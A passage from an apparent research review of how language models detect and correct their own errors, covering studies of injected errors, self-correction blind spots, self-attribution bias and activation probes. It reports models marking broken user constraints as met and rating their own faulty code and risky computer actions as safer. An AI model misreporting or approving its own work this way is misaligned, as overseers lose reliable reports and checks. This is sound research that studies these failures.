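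Reasoning helps when there is a clear rule to apply. When GPT-5.1 wrote word lists that had to follow such a rule, its F1 score was 67% without reasoning and 98% with it, presumably because it could test each word individually. Many tasks have no such rule. For example, no formula gives all the points a legal brief should cover.

### Dropped instructions

An instruction should be easier to check than a fact buried in a transcript, because the user has stated it as a requirement. Even so, *Omni-Workspace* (2026) found that agents lost track of long tasks most often by omitting a requirement.

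*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) compares missed formatting instructions to failures of prospective memory, which is memory for things one intends to do later. Three models followed a formatting instruction 86% to 89% of the time when given only a writing task, but 67% to 72% of the time when the prompt also contained five maths problems. Compliance fell most for instructions about the end of the response. With just one maths problem added, DeepSeek V3.1's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 percentage points, while its compliance with a ban on certain words did not change. Mittal argues that a closing phrase is easier to miss because it matters only once, long after the instruction, while a ban applies to every word the model writes.

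But the prompts were ambiguous. A typical prompt was a request for an essay in a certain format, followed by "Additionally, please also complete the following" and a maths problem. A model could reasonably end the essay with the required phrase and then solve the problem, which the checking program would count as a failure. This could explain much of the drop in compliance for closing phrases. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when Mittal put the instruction under a heading and added a reminder at the end, but this version also left out the original writing task, which removed the ambiguity.

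These experiments measure only whether models follow instructions. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) provides some evidence on whether models notice when they don't. Five commercial models developed ideas over several turns and then had to include a checklist of the user's constraints in their final message. Another language model judged that they had broken a constraint in 282 of 4,658 checks. Up to 229 of the broken constraints appeared in the models' own checklists. The models marked 223 of these as met, sometimes with a hedge, and flagged none as broken.

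The models flagged none of the constraints they had broken and none of the 4,052 they had kept, so their checklists didn't show which constraints were broken. In most cases the model restated the broken constraint in its final message, so it had not forgotten it. It may have misjudged whether its idea met the constraint, or marked the constraint as met without checking. The judge may also have been too strict, since a further check of 50 cases neither confirmed nor refuted its verdicts.

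### Rule-based mistakes: when the question contradicts the method

When a mistake comes from applying a wrong rule, the question often contains evidence that the rule is wrong. In ARC grid puzzles, for example, a solver can test a rule on the worked examples before using it. LeGris and colleagues found that only 1.7% of the human errors they could reproduce came from a rule that fitted every example, while about 77% came from rules that fitted none. If the recovered rules resemble the ones people had in mind, nearly all of these people could have detected their error by testing their rule on the examples. The figures for models are less detailed, but reasoning effort predicted how much the models' rules oversimplified the puzzle.

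*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate the first wrong step in solutions to maths problems, even when the prompt included a correct solution. Two solutions to the same problem can differ in style and in the order of their steps, so the model must work out which steps correspond before it can compare them. To make this easier, the researchers added a stage that rewrote the correct solution to resemble the faulty one as closely as possible.

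This tested whether a model could locate an error, whereas detecting that a solution is wrong only requires comparing the final answers. Correction can also fail. When Jiang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that one of its later solutions contained an error, it usually changed the wording but kept the faulty logic.

Misreadings pose a further problem because a model may misread the question the same way when it checks its answer. If it takes the harbour master's question to be about area, 12 times 7 will look right both times. Tie and colleagues sorted failed self-corrections on science and maths questions by cause. Reasoning errors, such as a misapplied formula, made up 33% of the failures, and misread questions or missing context made up 11%. Misreadings may make up a smaller share because they are rarer, not because they are easier to correct. To compare the two, we would also need to know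 how many errors of each type the models corrected.

Sometimes the question itself is wrong. In one example from *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a multiple-choice question asks which of four sentences has a typo in an underlined word, but none of them does. The model chose a sentence and argued that its word "then" was unnecessary, which is a complaint about style. According to the paper, the model knew the correct answer but picked the nearest option instead of correcting the question. That is hard to establish from the model's answer, but if the paper is right, the model detected the false premise and failed to report it. Telling the model that the question may be faulty would help in that case, but not if the model had never noticed the fault.

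### Knowledge-based mistakes: nothing to contradict the answer

If a false claim is firmly encoded in a model, the model's answer may be consistent with the question, its own working and its answers on later attempts, so checking for contradictions may not reveal the error. Asking the model to rate its confidence will not help either, because the rating will be high.

The trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues gives the clearest figures for how often a model detects and corrects its own factual errors. Gemma flagged 32% of its wrong answers, and answering a second time removed a net 15% of its errors. The rates for stable errors alone are probably lower, but the experiment did not separate them from variable ones.

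A model can sometimes detect an error it makes consistently. For example, a model that takes a fathom to be five feet may also have learned that "mark twain", the riverboat call for a depth of two fathoms, meant twelve feet of water. Asking again how long a fathom is will produce the same error, but asking how many feet "mark twain" meant might expose it. This works only if the model has learned other information that implies the correct fact, and if it gives that information more weight than its first answer.

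### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Li proposes that stronger models make fewer errors but that these are "deeper" and harder to correct. Li bases this on an experiment with three models and 500 of the more complex problems from the GSM8K school maths set. Each model judged its own wrong solutions. In separate tests, it tried to correct them, first without help and then with a hint it had generated about where the error was. The brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals.

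| Model | First accuracy | Errors | Detected | Corrected unaided | Corrected with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% (37–75) | 17% (6–35) | 27% (12–46) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 82% (75–87) | 27% (20–34) | 15% (10–22) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% (6–16) | 29% (22–37) | 13% (8–19) |

The results are good evidence that detection and correction are separate abilities. Haiku flagged 15 of its errors but corrected 43, so it must have corrected many that it had approved in the detection test. It could do this by solving the problem again without recognizing that anything was wrong. GPT-3.5 flagged more errors than it corrected, 137 compared with 45.

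Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so the study has no false-alarm rates and can't show which model was the better checker. DeepSeek corrected 8 errors with a hint and only 5 without, which contradicts Li's conclusion that hints made every model worse.

Li bases the proposal about error depth on one result: the most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors. Each model also labelled its own errors by type. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, 37% of Haiku's and 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's other errors were faulty logic and misread problems. Li argues that calculation errors are shallow and easy to fix on a second look, while the other types require the model to rethink the problem.

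This is plausible, but the experiment provides little support for it. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and correcting three more would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The confidence intervals for correction all overlap. If all three models had the same underlying correction rate, a gap this large between DeepSeek and the other two would appear by chance about one time in five.

The labels are even weaker evidence. A model that can't find its error is unlikely to classify it reliably. DeepSeek's percentages (44%, 33% and 22%) also can't come from 30 errors, since 13 out of 30 is 43% and 14 out of 30 is 47%. They match 4, 3 and 2 errors out of 9, so the labels may cover less than a third of its errors.

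The two weaker models don't fit the proposal either. GPT-3.5 had a much larger share of calculation errors than Haiku, so it should have corrected more of its errors, but it corrected slightly fewer. If each type of error were equally correctable for both models, they would have corrected about 23% of calculation errors and 33% of the others, the reverse of what Li proposes.

All three models are also old, and school maths is now easy for the best models. The results from Kang and colleagues cover somewhat newer models. DeepSeek-R1 gave more accurate first answers than Qwen3-8B on all five of their maths tests. Reflection removed a smaller share of DeepSeek-R1's errors than of Qwen3-8B's on three tests, a larger share on one and the same share on the other. This slightly favours Li's proposal, but some of the tests left only a handful of errors to correct. The difference between easy and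 hard tests was much larger than the difference between the models, and it appeared in both. If errors on hard problems are harder to correct, a model that no longer fails on easy problems will correct a smaller share of its remaining errors.

A stronger model could detect a smaller share of its own errors without being any worse at checking. Suppose a weaker model makes 60 calculation errors and 40 misreadings, and detects 80% of the calculation errors and 30% of the misreadings. It detects 60 of its 100 errors. A stronger model detects each type at the same rate but makes only 5 calculation errors and 20 misreadings, so it detects 10 of its 25 errors. Its overall detection rate is 40% rather than 60%, even though it misses only 15 errors and the weaker model misses 40.

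Given the same set of errors, newer and larger models often find more of them, as Claude 4 Sonnet did with the missing lines of poetry. A proper test of Li's proposal would need errors from models of different strengths, labelled by people who don't know which model made them, and correct answers mixed in to measure false alarms.

### How the order compares with the human one

People in laboratory studies usually detected slips more often than mistakes, and had particular trouble detecting their own omissions. Models resemble people most closely in their trouble with omissions. Both small and large models detected additions more easily than omissions, in texts as different as poems, word lists and medical notes. This difficulty shrinks when the model can check against a complete list, and it has almost disappeared for poems and number sequences.

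The human order is a less reliable guide for slips. People can compare a slip with what they meant to do, whereas the small models in the arithmetic study mostly compared the written numbers with each other. A model that recalculates in writing should do better, and if current models do this, slips would be the easiest type for them to catch.

Among mistakes, evidence suggests that models detect a wrong method more easily than a false fact, because the question can contradict the method. Pilots in Alexander's study showed the opposite pattern, noticing half of their knowledge-based mistakes but few of their rule-based ones. Pilots keep receiving information from their instruments and air traffic control, whereas a model that checks an answer from memory gets no new information. In the video games Liu and colleagues used, where every move produced a result, models corrected about three-quarters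 of their false beliefs.

None of these studies measured how well one model detects all four types of error in its own output, so the order in the table comes from combining results from different models and tasks.

| Type | What the model could compare its output with | Evidence on detection | Evidence on correction | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Earlier numbers in its own text, or a fresh calculation | Small models caught most mismatched numbers but few wrong sums that the answer repeated | Reflection removed two-thirds of errors on easy maths, but the types are unknown | Strong for small models and simple sums, weak for current models |
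| Lapse: missing content | The source, or a list of what should be there | Close to chance for medical notes until the judge listed the facts; nearly perfect for poems with a recent model | Two smaller models restored 10% to 15% of deleted words | Fairly strong, but almost entirely from injected errors |
| Lapse: dropped instruction | The request | Models flagged none of the broken constraints in their own checklists | Reminders raised compliance, but the prompts differed in other ways | Weak, because a language model decided which constraints were broken |
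| Rule-based mistake | The question and any worked examples | Models struggled to locate wrong steps even beside a correct solution | One model mostly reworded later solutions and kept the faulty logic | Moderate for locating errors, weak for false premises |
| Knowledge-based mistake | Other facts the model has learned | Gemma flagged 32% of its wrong trivia answers | A second answer removed a net 15% of Gemma's errors | Moderate for trivia, weak for stable errors, which the study did not separate |

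## Experiments that change only whose error it appears to be

A model can miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the error the same and changing who seems to have made it, much as psychologists did when they presented people's own arguments as someone else's. If a model rejects a claim in a user's message but accepts the same claim in its own text, lack of knowledge can't be the reason it missed the error.

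### False claims in a new conversation

In an early version of this test, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. When the researchers asked it separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no.

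Zhang and colleagues showed ChatGPT and GPT-4 their own false justifications in new conversations. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers used the term "snowballing" for an early error that leads a model to make others it would otherwise avoid.

However, the new conversation changed more than the apparent author. The researchers had already picked out the false claim, so the model no longer had to find it. And because all the claims were false, a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well.

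Snowballing also occurred when models reasoned before answering. Telling the models to think step by step greatly reduced their errors, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it could reject when shown the claim separately. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an admission of error and then a correct solution.

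### The same error in two places

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show which parts are the user's turns and which are its own. An experimenter can therefore insert an error into the model's turn that the model never wrote. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used this to build two matched conditions. In one, the error is in the model's turn and the model continues from there. In the other, the same error is in the user's message and the model replies to it. Tsui counted how often the model went on to reach the right answer, and defined the self-correction blind spot as:

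blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

A blind spot of 0% means the location of the error makes no difference, and 100% means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 openly available models without reasoning training. The table shows their average accuracy on each of the three test sets, and the last column gives the blind spot calculated from those averages.

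| Test set | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, with "Wait" added | Blind spot without "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% | 45% |
| School maths with an injected error | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% | 79% |
| Harder maths with errors that language models had made | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% | 68% |

Tsui describes the blind spot as consistent across model families and sizes, but models differed greatly. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3 14B, with reasoning off, recovered from 0.4%.

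Some of the gap may have little to do with authorship. If the model's turn already contains "The answer is 3", the response looks complete and the model can stop, whereas a user's message with the same error calls for a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of authorship from that of position in the conversation, and limits the claims to conversational role.

When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, which supports the view that the models had the knowledge they needed. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Every item in the test contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. This could happen often, as it did when Llama 3 was asked "Are you sure?"

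### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a model into an assistant. These are mostly polished answers. In five widely used collections, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hmm" that signal a change of mind. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

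To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can also shrink if a model becomes worse at correcting the user's errors. This happened on two of the three test sets, but it explains only a small part of the change. On school maths, accuracy fell from about 65% to 56% when the error was in the user's turn, but rose from 2% to 36% when it was in the model's turn. Over 98% of the training examples were not about maths, so the model probably learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than new mathematical knowledge.

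Kang and colleagues had found that examples of successful correction made their models no better at correcting errors. That result may be compatible with Tsui's, because Kang and colleagues measured recovery from the models' own errors, whereas Tsui measured recovery from injected ones.

Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the end of each error in both conditions and averaged the difference:

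d = average of (activations with the error in the model's turn − activations with the error in the user's turn)

Subtracting a multiple of d while the model processed an error in its own turn made it behave more as if the error were the user's. On school maths, this raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8% at a moderate strength, and to 31.4% at the highest strength tested. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. A direction calculated from school maths also worked on the other test sets, except on the trivial questions for Qwen, because Qwen had little blind spot there to remove.

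This is good evidence that the conversational role affects correction in these two models. It can't be the whole explanation, because even the strongest steering left Llama well below the 65% it reached when the error was in the user's turn. "Wait" barely moved the activations along d, so it must work mostly in some other way.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation, but it has serious faults. They treat an error as a disturbance in the model's internal state and calculate a number, ρ, that indicates whether the disturbance grows or fades as the model writes. In their theory, a blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, and a word such as "Wait" works if the relative size of its own disturbance exceeds this threshold:

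κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so almost any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is "vacuous" there, yet this is the only range in which their theory predicts a blind spot. To explain the "Wait" result, they set ρ to 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot to remove. Their proof also treats the user's errors as text and the model's as internal disturbances, although in Tsui's experiment both were inserted text. They also argue that correction requires reinforcement learning and can't come from training on examples, but their proof covers only examples without errors. Tsui removed most of the blind spot by training on examples with corrections.

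### What happens with a model's own errors

The 64.5% figure comes from injected errors, and the results for models' own errors are far less encouraging. Tsui took maths and factual errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

The blind spot formula is not useful for the models' own errors, because by definition the models had corrected none of them in their own turn. But these errors can be compared directly with injected ones. Of every 100 errors injected into school maths, the 14 models corrected about 18 in their own turn and about 88 in the user's turn, so they failed to correct only about 12 when the error seemed to be the user's. Of every 100 errors of their own, the three small models failed to correct about 89 to 96 when the error seemed to be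 the user's.

Difficulty explains some of this difference but probably not all of it. Llama 3.1 8B corrected about 65% of the errors injected into school maths, but only 10% of its own errors in one collection of maths problems. Leaving out the olympiad-level problems raised the second figure only to 12%. The sample was also unfavourable to the models because it excluded any error that a model had noticed and fixed while writing, leaving only those that a later review would have to find.

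Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. This range could be too low, because the test counts corrections and not detections. But it could also be too high, because some of the successes may be lucky second attempts. The injected errors show that a model can fail to use what it knows, but they are weak evidence of how many of its real errors have this cause.

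### Repairing an error without mentioning it

A model can also correct an error without acknowledging it. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested this by inserting a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asking the model to check its reasoning and point out anything wrong. In other versions, they repeated the claim as a user's message, a tool's output or a note from the system's memory before making the same request.

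They tested 12 combinations of models and tasks, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of the 12, at least one of these versions significantly raised the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The model had failed to flag the claim in all of these problems when it wasn't asked to check, so the figures exaggerate how much the change would help on ordinary problems.

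The accuracy of the final answers changed much less than the share of wrong claims flagged. Llama 3.3 70B flagged none of the wrong claims in its own reasoning, but gave the right final answer to 70% of the maths problems. When the claims also appeared as memory notes, it flagged 87% of them and got 57% of the answers right, a fall that could be due to chance. Qwen2.5 72B went from flagging 17% to flagging 70%, while its final accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%.

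In Tsui's experiment, moving the error had a large effect on final answers. This result probably differs from Chen and colleagues' partly because they asked the models to check in every condition and Tsui did not. Once asked, the models could often work out the right answer whether or not they mentioned the wrong claim.

Repeating the claim also drew attention to it, so Chen and colleagues ran a version that put the second copy in the model's own reasoning too. Qwen2.5 72B then flagged only 23%, so repetition explains little of the increase. General warnings did not help either. Qwen flagged 3% when told that its earlier thoughts might contain errors.

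Chen and colleagues conclude that models have trouble treating a claim in their own reasoning as something they can single out and reject. This is plausible, but who made the claim doesn't fully explain the results. Presenting the claim as a tool's output raised Llama's rate on maths only from 0% to 3%, even though a tool is also an outside source. The wording of the label also mattered, since Qwen's rate fell from 70% to 30% when a meaningless label replaced "memory".

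### Judging finished work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate finished code and actions in the same response that produced the work, in the next turn, or in a fresh context (a new conversation where the work appeared in the user's message). Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same work as safer or more correct when the conversation makes the work look like its own.

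For code, Khullar and colleagues could check the ratings by running each project's tests. GPT-5's ratings of its own code had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same response. Given one working and one faulty piece of code, GPT-5 would rank them wrongly about 1% of the time in a fresh context, but 8% to 11% of the time when the code was presented as its own. The AUROC fell mainly because GPT-5 rated faulty code higher.

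An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for predicting test results without running the tests, so the exact figures may not hold for other projects. But the comparison shows that GPT-5 could recognize much of its own faulty code, and was worse at doing so right after writing the code.

This result is more encouraging than Tsui's about how models handle their own errors, but the two studies measured different abilities. GPT-5 only had to tell good code from bad, while Tsui's much smaller models had to produce the right answer.

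The bias was much weaker when a model judged another model's work. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation made the code look like Claude's own. A developer who tests a self-reviewing model on another model's code could therefore miss the problem.

Models' average ratings of code typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the request attributed the code to the model itself, to another model or to no one. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models recognize work they have just produced, but they did not establish how.

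The bias also appeared when models judged the risk of actions they had taken on a computer. Models rated some actions near the top of the risk scale in a fresh context, but at zero after taking them. Large shifts toward higher risk were 5 to 10 times less common. In one test on code with security flaws, models were five times as likely to approve the code when it looked like their own. The test included no safe code, so it can't show whether the stricter reviews would also have blocked good work.

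Khullar and colleagues' results for essays that the models had not written are harder to interpret. The researchers describe shifts in the models' favour as more common, but in their ranking by average shift, seven of the ten models became more critical of essays presented as their own. This may be another sign that the bias depends on the model having actually produced the work.

### Does a fresh context help?

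If the bias comes from judging work in the conversation that produced it, reviewing the work in a new conversation should reduce it. Song (2026, *Cross-Context Review*) tested this by injecting five errors into each of 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Reviews in a new conversation had an average F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original conversation and 21.7% for a second review there.

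The fresh review was clearly better than the second review in the original conversation, but its lead over a single review could have been due to chance. An earlier version of the paper claimed an advantage over both, but Song withdrew part of that claim after finding that one set of single-review records could not be verified and that the original tests had covered only the first of three runs.

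These results don't contradict those of Khullar and colleagues, because Claude had not made the injected errors, and the bias is weakest for work that isn't the model's own. The fresh reviews still found only 27% of the errors. Song also had Claude review the work in a new conversation that included the original instructions. That version scored 23.8%, so there is no sign that lacking the instructions hurt the fresh reviews.

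### Why reasoning removes one effect but not the other

Reasoning models had almost no blind spot in Tsui's study, and some corrected errors slightly more often in their own turn than in the user's. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was an exception, with a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions. But Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in reasoning models too, and giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce it.

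The two studies tested models at different points. Tsui's models encountered the error while still writing and could change course before giving a final answer. Reasoning training gives models a lot of practice at this. Khullar and colleagues asked the model to judge a piece of code or an action after it had committed to it. Training a model to change course while writing may not make it judge its finished work more strictly.

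An experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) supports the idea that commitment matters. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, they had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then answer again with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In most versions, they also added advice from a fictitious second model before the second answer. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when there was no advice.

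Kumaran and colleagues found the same tendency in o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so the ability to reason does not remove it. But the rates include changes made to right answers as well as wrong ones. They therefore show that a visible answer makes a model more reluctant to change its mind, not that it makes the model worse at detecting errors.

The source of the errors could also explain the different results. Tsui's errors were injected, which can make them easier to detect, as it did for Gemma. A reasoning model might correct nearly all the errors injected into its turn and still miss more of those that came from its own reasoning. In Chen and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 flagged every inserted claim, even when the claim appeared only in its reasoning. Qwen3 30B, also a reasoning model, flagged 53% of the claims when they appeared only in its reasoning and 83% when they also appeared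 as memory notes, so reasoning training does not always remove the effect of the label, even for injected errors.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test one reasoning model on its own errors, both while it is writing and after it has finished. They could interrupt the model just after an error to see whether it recovers, then let it finish and ask it to judge its work, once in the same conversation and once in a fresh one. If the model recovered from most of its errors while writing but approved them afterwards, commitment would be the better explanation. If it rarely recovered at either stage, the small blind spot in Tsui's study would be due more to the use of injected errors.

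## Signals of error inside the model

A model's activations may contain information about its errors that is missing from its text. If so, the model misses some errors because it fails to use or report information it already has.

Researchers usually look for such signals with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. They record the activations for many answers, give each answer a label such as "right" or "wrong", and find a weighted sum of the activations that separates the labels. The probe's estimate for a new answer is:

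P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w · h is their weighted sum, and b is a constant. Training sets the weights w and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

If a probe successfully predicts labels that record whether each answer was right, the activations contain information related to correctness. When the labels are the model's own verdicts, success shows only that the verdict can be predicted from the activations before the model gives it, and that verdict may be mistaken.

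### Reading Gemma's verdict in advance

The trivia study by Kumaran and colleagues used probes to predict how Gemma 3 27B would judge and revise its answers. For each question, the procedure went as follows:

1. Gemma answered without explaining and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. A new prompt showed Gemma the question and its answer, followed by a line break and a request to verify the answer with Y or N.
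3. The researchers recorded the activations at the line break.
4. Gemma saw its verdict and gave a second answer.

Gemma processes text from left to right, so at the line break it had processed the question and the answer but not the request to check the answer. Any evaluation found there therefore formed without that request.

Gemma approved most of its wrong answers, but its second answers were still slightly more accurate than its first. Because Gemma always output the most likely word, Kumaran and colleagues argue that the gain must come from a new evaluation rather than a lucky second sample. But Gemma was instructed not to reason in its first answers, and its second answers often included reasoning, so the reasoning could explain part of the gain.

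Gemma was better at recognizing planted wrong answers than its own. The prompt called the planted ones "the candidate's answer", so the two sets also differed in their apparent author. A more important difference is that Gemma could answer most of the questions with planted answers, while its own wrong answers were all to questions it had just failed. When it replaced a planted answer, the replacement was right 83% to 89% of the time.

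The next table shows how well different measures predicted what Gemma would do. All the values are AUROCs.

| What was predicted | Probability of the answer's words | Stated confidence | Behavioural measures combined | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's verdict, all answers | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Gemma's verdict, wrong answers only | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Whether Gemma changed a wrong answer | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
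| Whether a changed wrong answer became right | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The combined measures in the first row include whether the answer was right, and those in the last two rows include how strongly Gemma favoured Y or N. In a separate analysis in the paper, word probabilities scored 0.48 and stated confidence scored 0.74 for verdicts on wrong answers. The probe that scored 0.96 was trained only on wrong answers, while one trained on all answers scored 0.89 on the wrong ones.

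Word probabilities and stated confidence predicted about equally well whether an answer was correct (0.76 and 0.74), but word probabilities barely predicted which wrong answers Gemma would flag. This supports the second-order account, in which the model judges its answer using a different signal from the one it used to choose it.

The 0.96 measures how well the probe predicted which errors Gemma would flag and which it would approve, not the probe's ability to find errors. So for most of the errors Gemma approved, the activations also predicted approval. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the activations contain more information about accuracy than Gemma's stated confidence does, but to establish that, they would need a probe trained on whether the first answer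 was right.

There is some evidence that Gemma's activations reflected doubt it did not report. Gemma later changed 27% of the wrong answers it had approved. Its activations predicted which ones it would change with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the behavioural measures.

The activations were much less informative about which errors Gemma could fix (AUROC 0.61), but the behavioural measures did no better than chance. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave a similar result (0.68). The signal also seems to be specific to the task. This probe's AUROC was close to chance (0.5) when the researchers trained it on trivia and tested it on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and also when they swapped the two tasks.

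### Does the model use the signal?

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model does. To test whether Gemma used the signal, Kumaran and colleagues took 1,000 questions and replaced the input representation of each answer's words with an average from other questions, so that Gemma could no longer tell which answer it was checking. Gemma's d' fell from 1.17 to 0.09.

They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring those at the line break at layer 30 brought d' back to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring those at the next position had no effect, even though a probe could predict the verdict from that position too.

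This is good evidence that the activations at the line break can influence the verdict. They are not essential, because replacing them with an average while leaving the answer intact made almost no difference. Replacing the activations at both the line break and the answer's last word did more damage at some layers than replacing those at the last word alone, so Gemma appears to store the information in both places.

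The information at the line break may be a finished evaluation of the answer, or a copy of the answer that later layers could evaluate. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. The researchers regard the line break as a cleaner place to look because it isn't part of the answer, but it could still carry a copy.

### Arithmetic errors

Arithmetic allows a more direct test, because researchers can look inside the model for the correct result as well as a sign of error. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit addition problems and read its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result. They trained one probe to predict the first digit the model would write and another to predict the correct first digit. In the later layers, both probes were right about 90% of the time, even though the model's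 answer was wrong in half of the cases. When the two predictions disagreed, the model had probably made an error, so the researchers used disagreement as an error detector. Most of the detectors they built, including this one, were over 90% accurate.

Probes could recover the digits of both numbers by layer 5, with 88% to 100% accuracy, but could read the correct sum only much later. This suggests that the probes weren't simply reading the two numbers and adding them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model probably holds partial, noisy information about the right result and fails to make full use of it.

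A probe that placed the digits along a straight scale failed, while one that arranged them around a circle worked. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

The researchers next applied a detector trained on plain sums to 685 steps from GSM8K school maths problems, adapted so that every step was an addition written as an equation. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. If about half the steps were wrong, as the paper's description implies, the detector caught roughly half of the errors and wrongly flagged about 6% of the correct steps.

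Telling the model about the flagged steps helped very little. With the best wording, such as "That step looks suspicious", it corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and kept all 22 right answers. A more forceful message corrected only 16 errors and made one right answer wrong. Correcting errors was harder than detecting them here. The activations may have contained information about the correct digit, but the model usually still wrote a wrong number when asked to redo the sum.

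### Probes on reasoning models

A reasoning model often reaches several possible answers before it finishes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict which of these intermediate answers were right, using labels based on the true answers. Across six models and four sets of maths and logic problems, most AUROCs were between 0.7 and 0.9. The probes transferred unevenly between subjects. For one model, a probe trained on school maths scored 0.82 on school maths but only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

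In a test on harder maths problems, the researchers stopped the same model as soon as the probe's estimate passed 85%. This cut the text it generated by 24% and barely changed its accuracy (88.6% to 88.2%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model does not make full use of its information about whether its answers are correct. The experiment supports this for right answers, which the model kept rechecking unnecessarily, but doesn't show that the model could have caught more of its wrong ones.

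Much of what these probes detect may also be visible in the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a classifier that used only features of the written trace, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. On hard maths problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both Qwen3 models tested. The text classifier scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

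They also sorted wrong traces by type of failure. They had the model continue each trace several times from various points and counted how often it reached the right answer. In some traces, success remained possible until one step, after which nearly every continuation failed. In others, which they call near misses, success was still possible at every point they tested.

For the larger model, the probe failed to flag 81% of the traces ruined by one step, giving them at least an even chance of being right. It also failed to flag 47% of the near misses. No single probe located the ruinous step better than always guessing a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. The labels were noisy because they came from at most 16 continuations at each point, so a better probe may still be possible. But these results give little support to the idea that a correctness probe can direct a model to the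 step it should fix.

### A signal the model does not report

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that models detect their reasoning errors internally but still express confidence. A probe on Qwen2.5 3B predicted which of the model's maths solutions were wrong with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. In 65% of the wrong solutions, the model stated high confidence while the probe gave a high error score.

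The probe learned from an answer key which activation patterns accompany errors. The experiment doesn't show that the model itself can interpret those patterns, so the researchers go too far when they describe the result as concealment.

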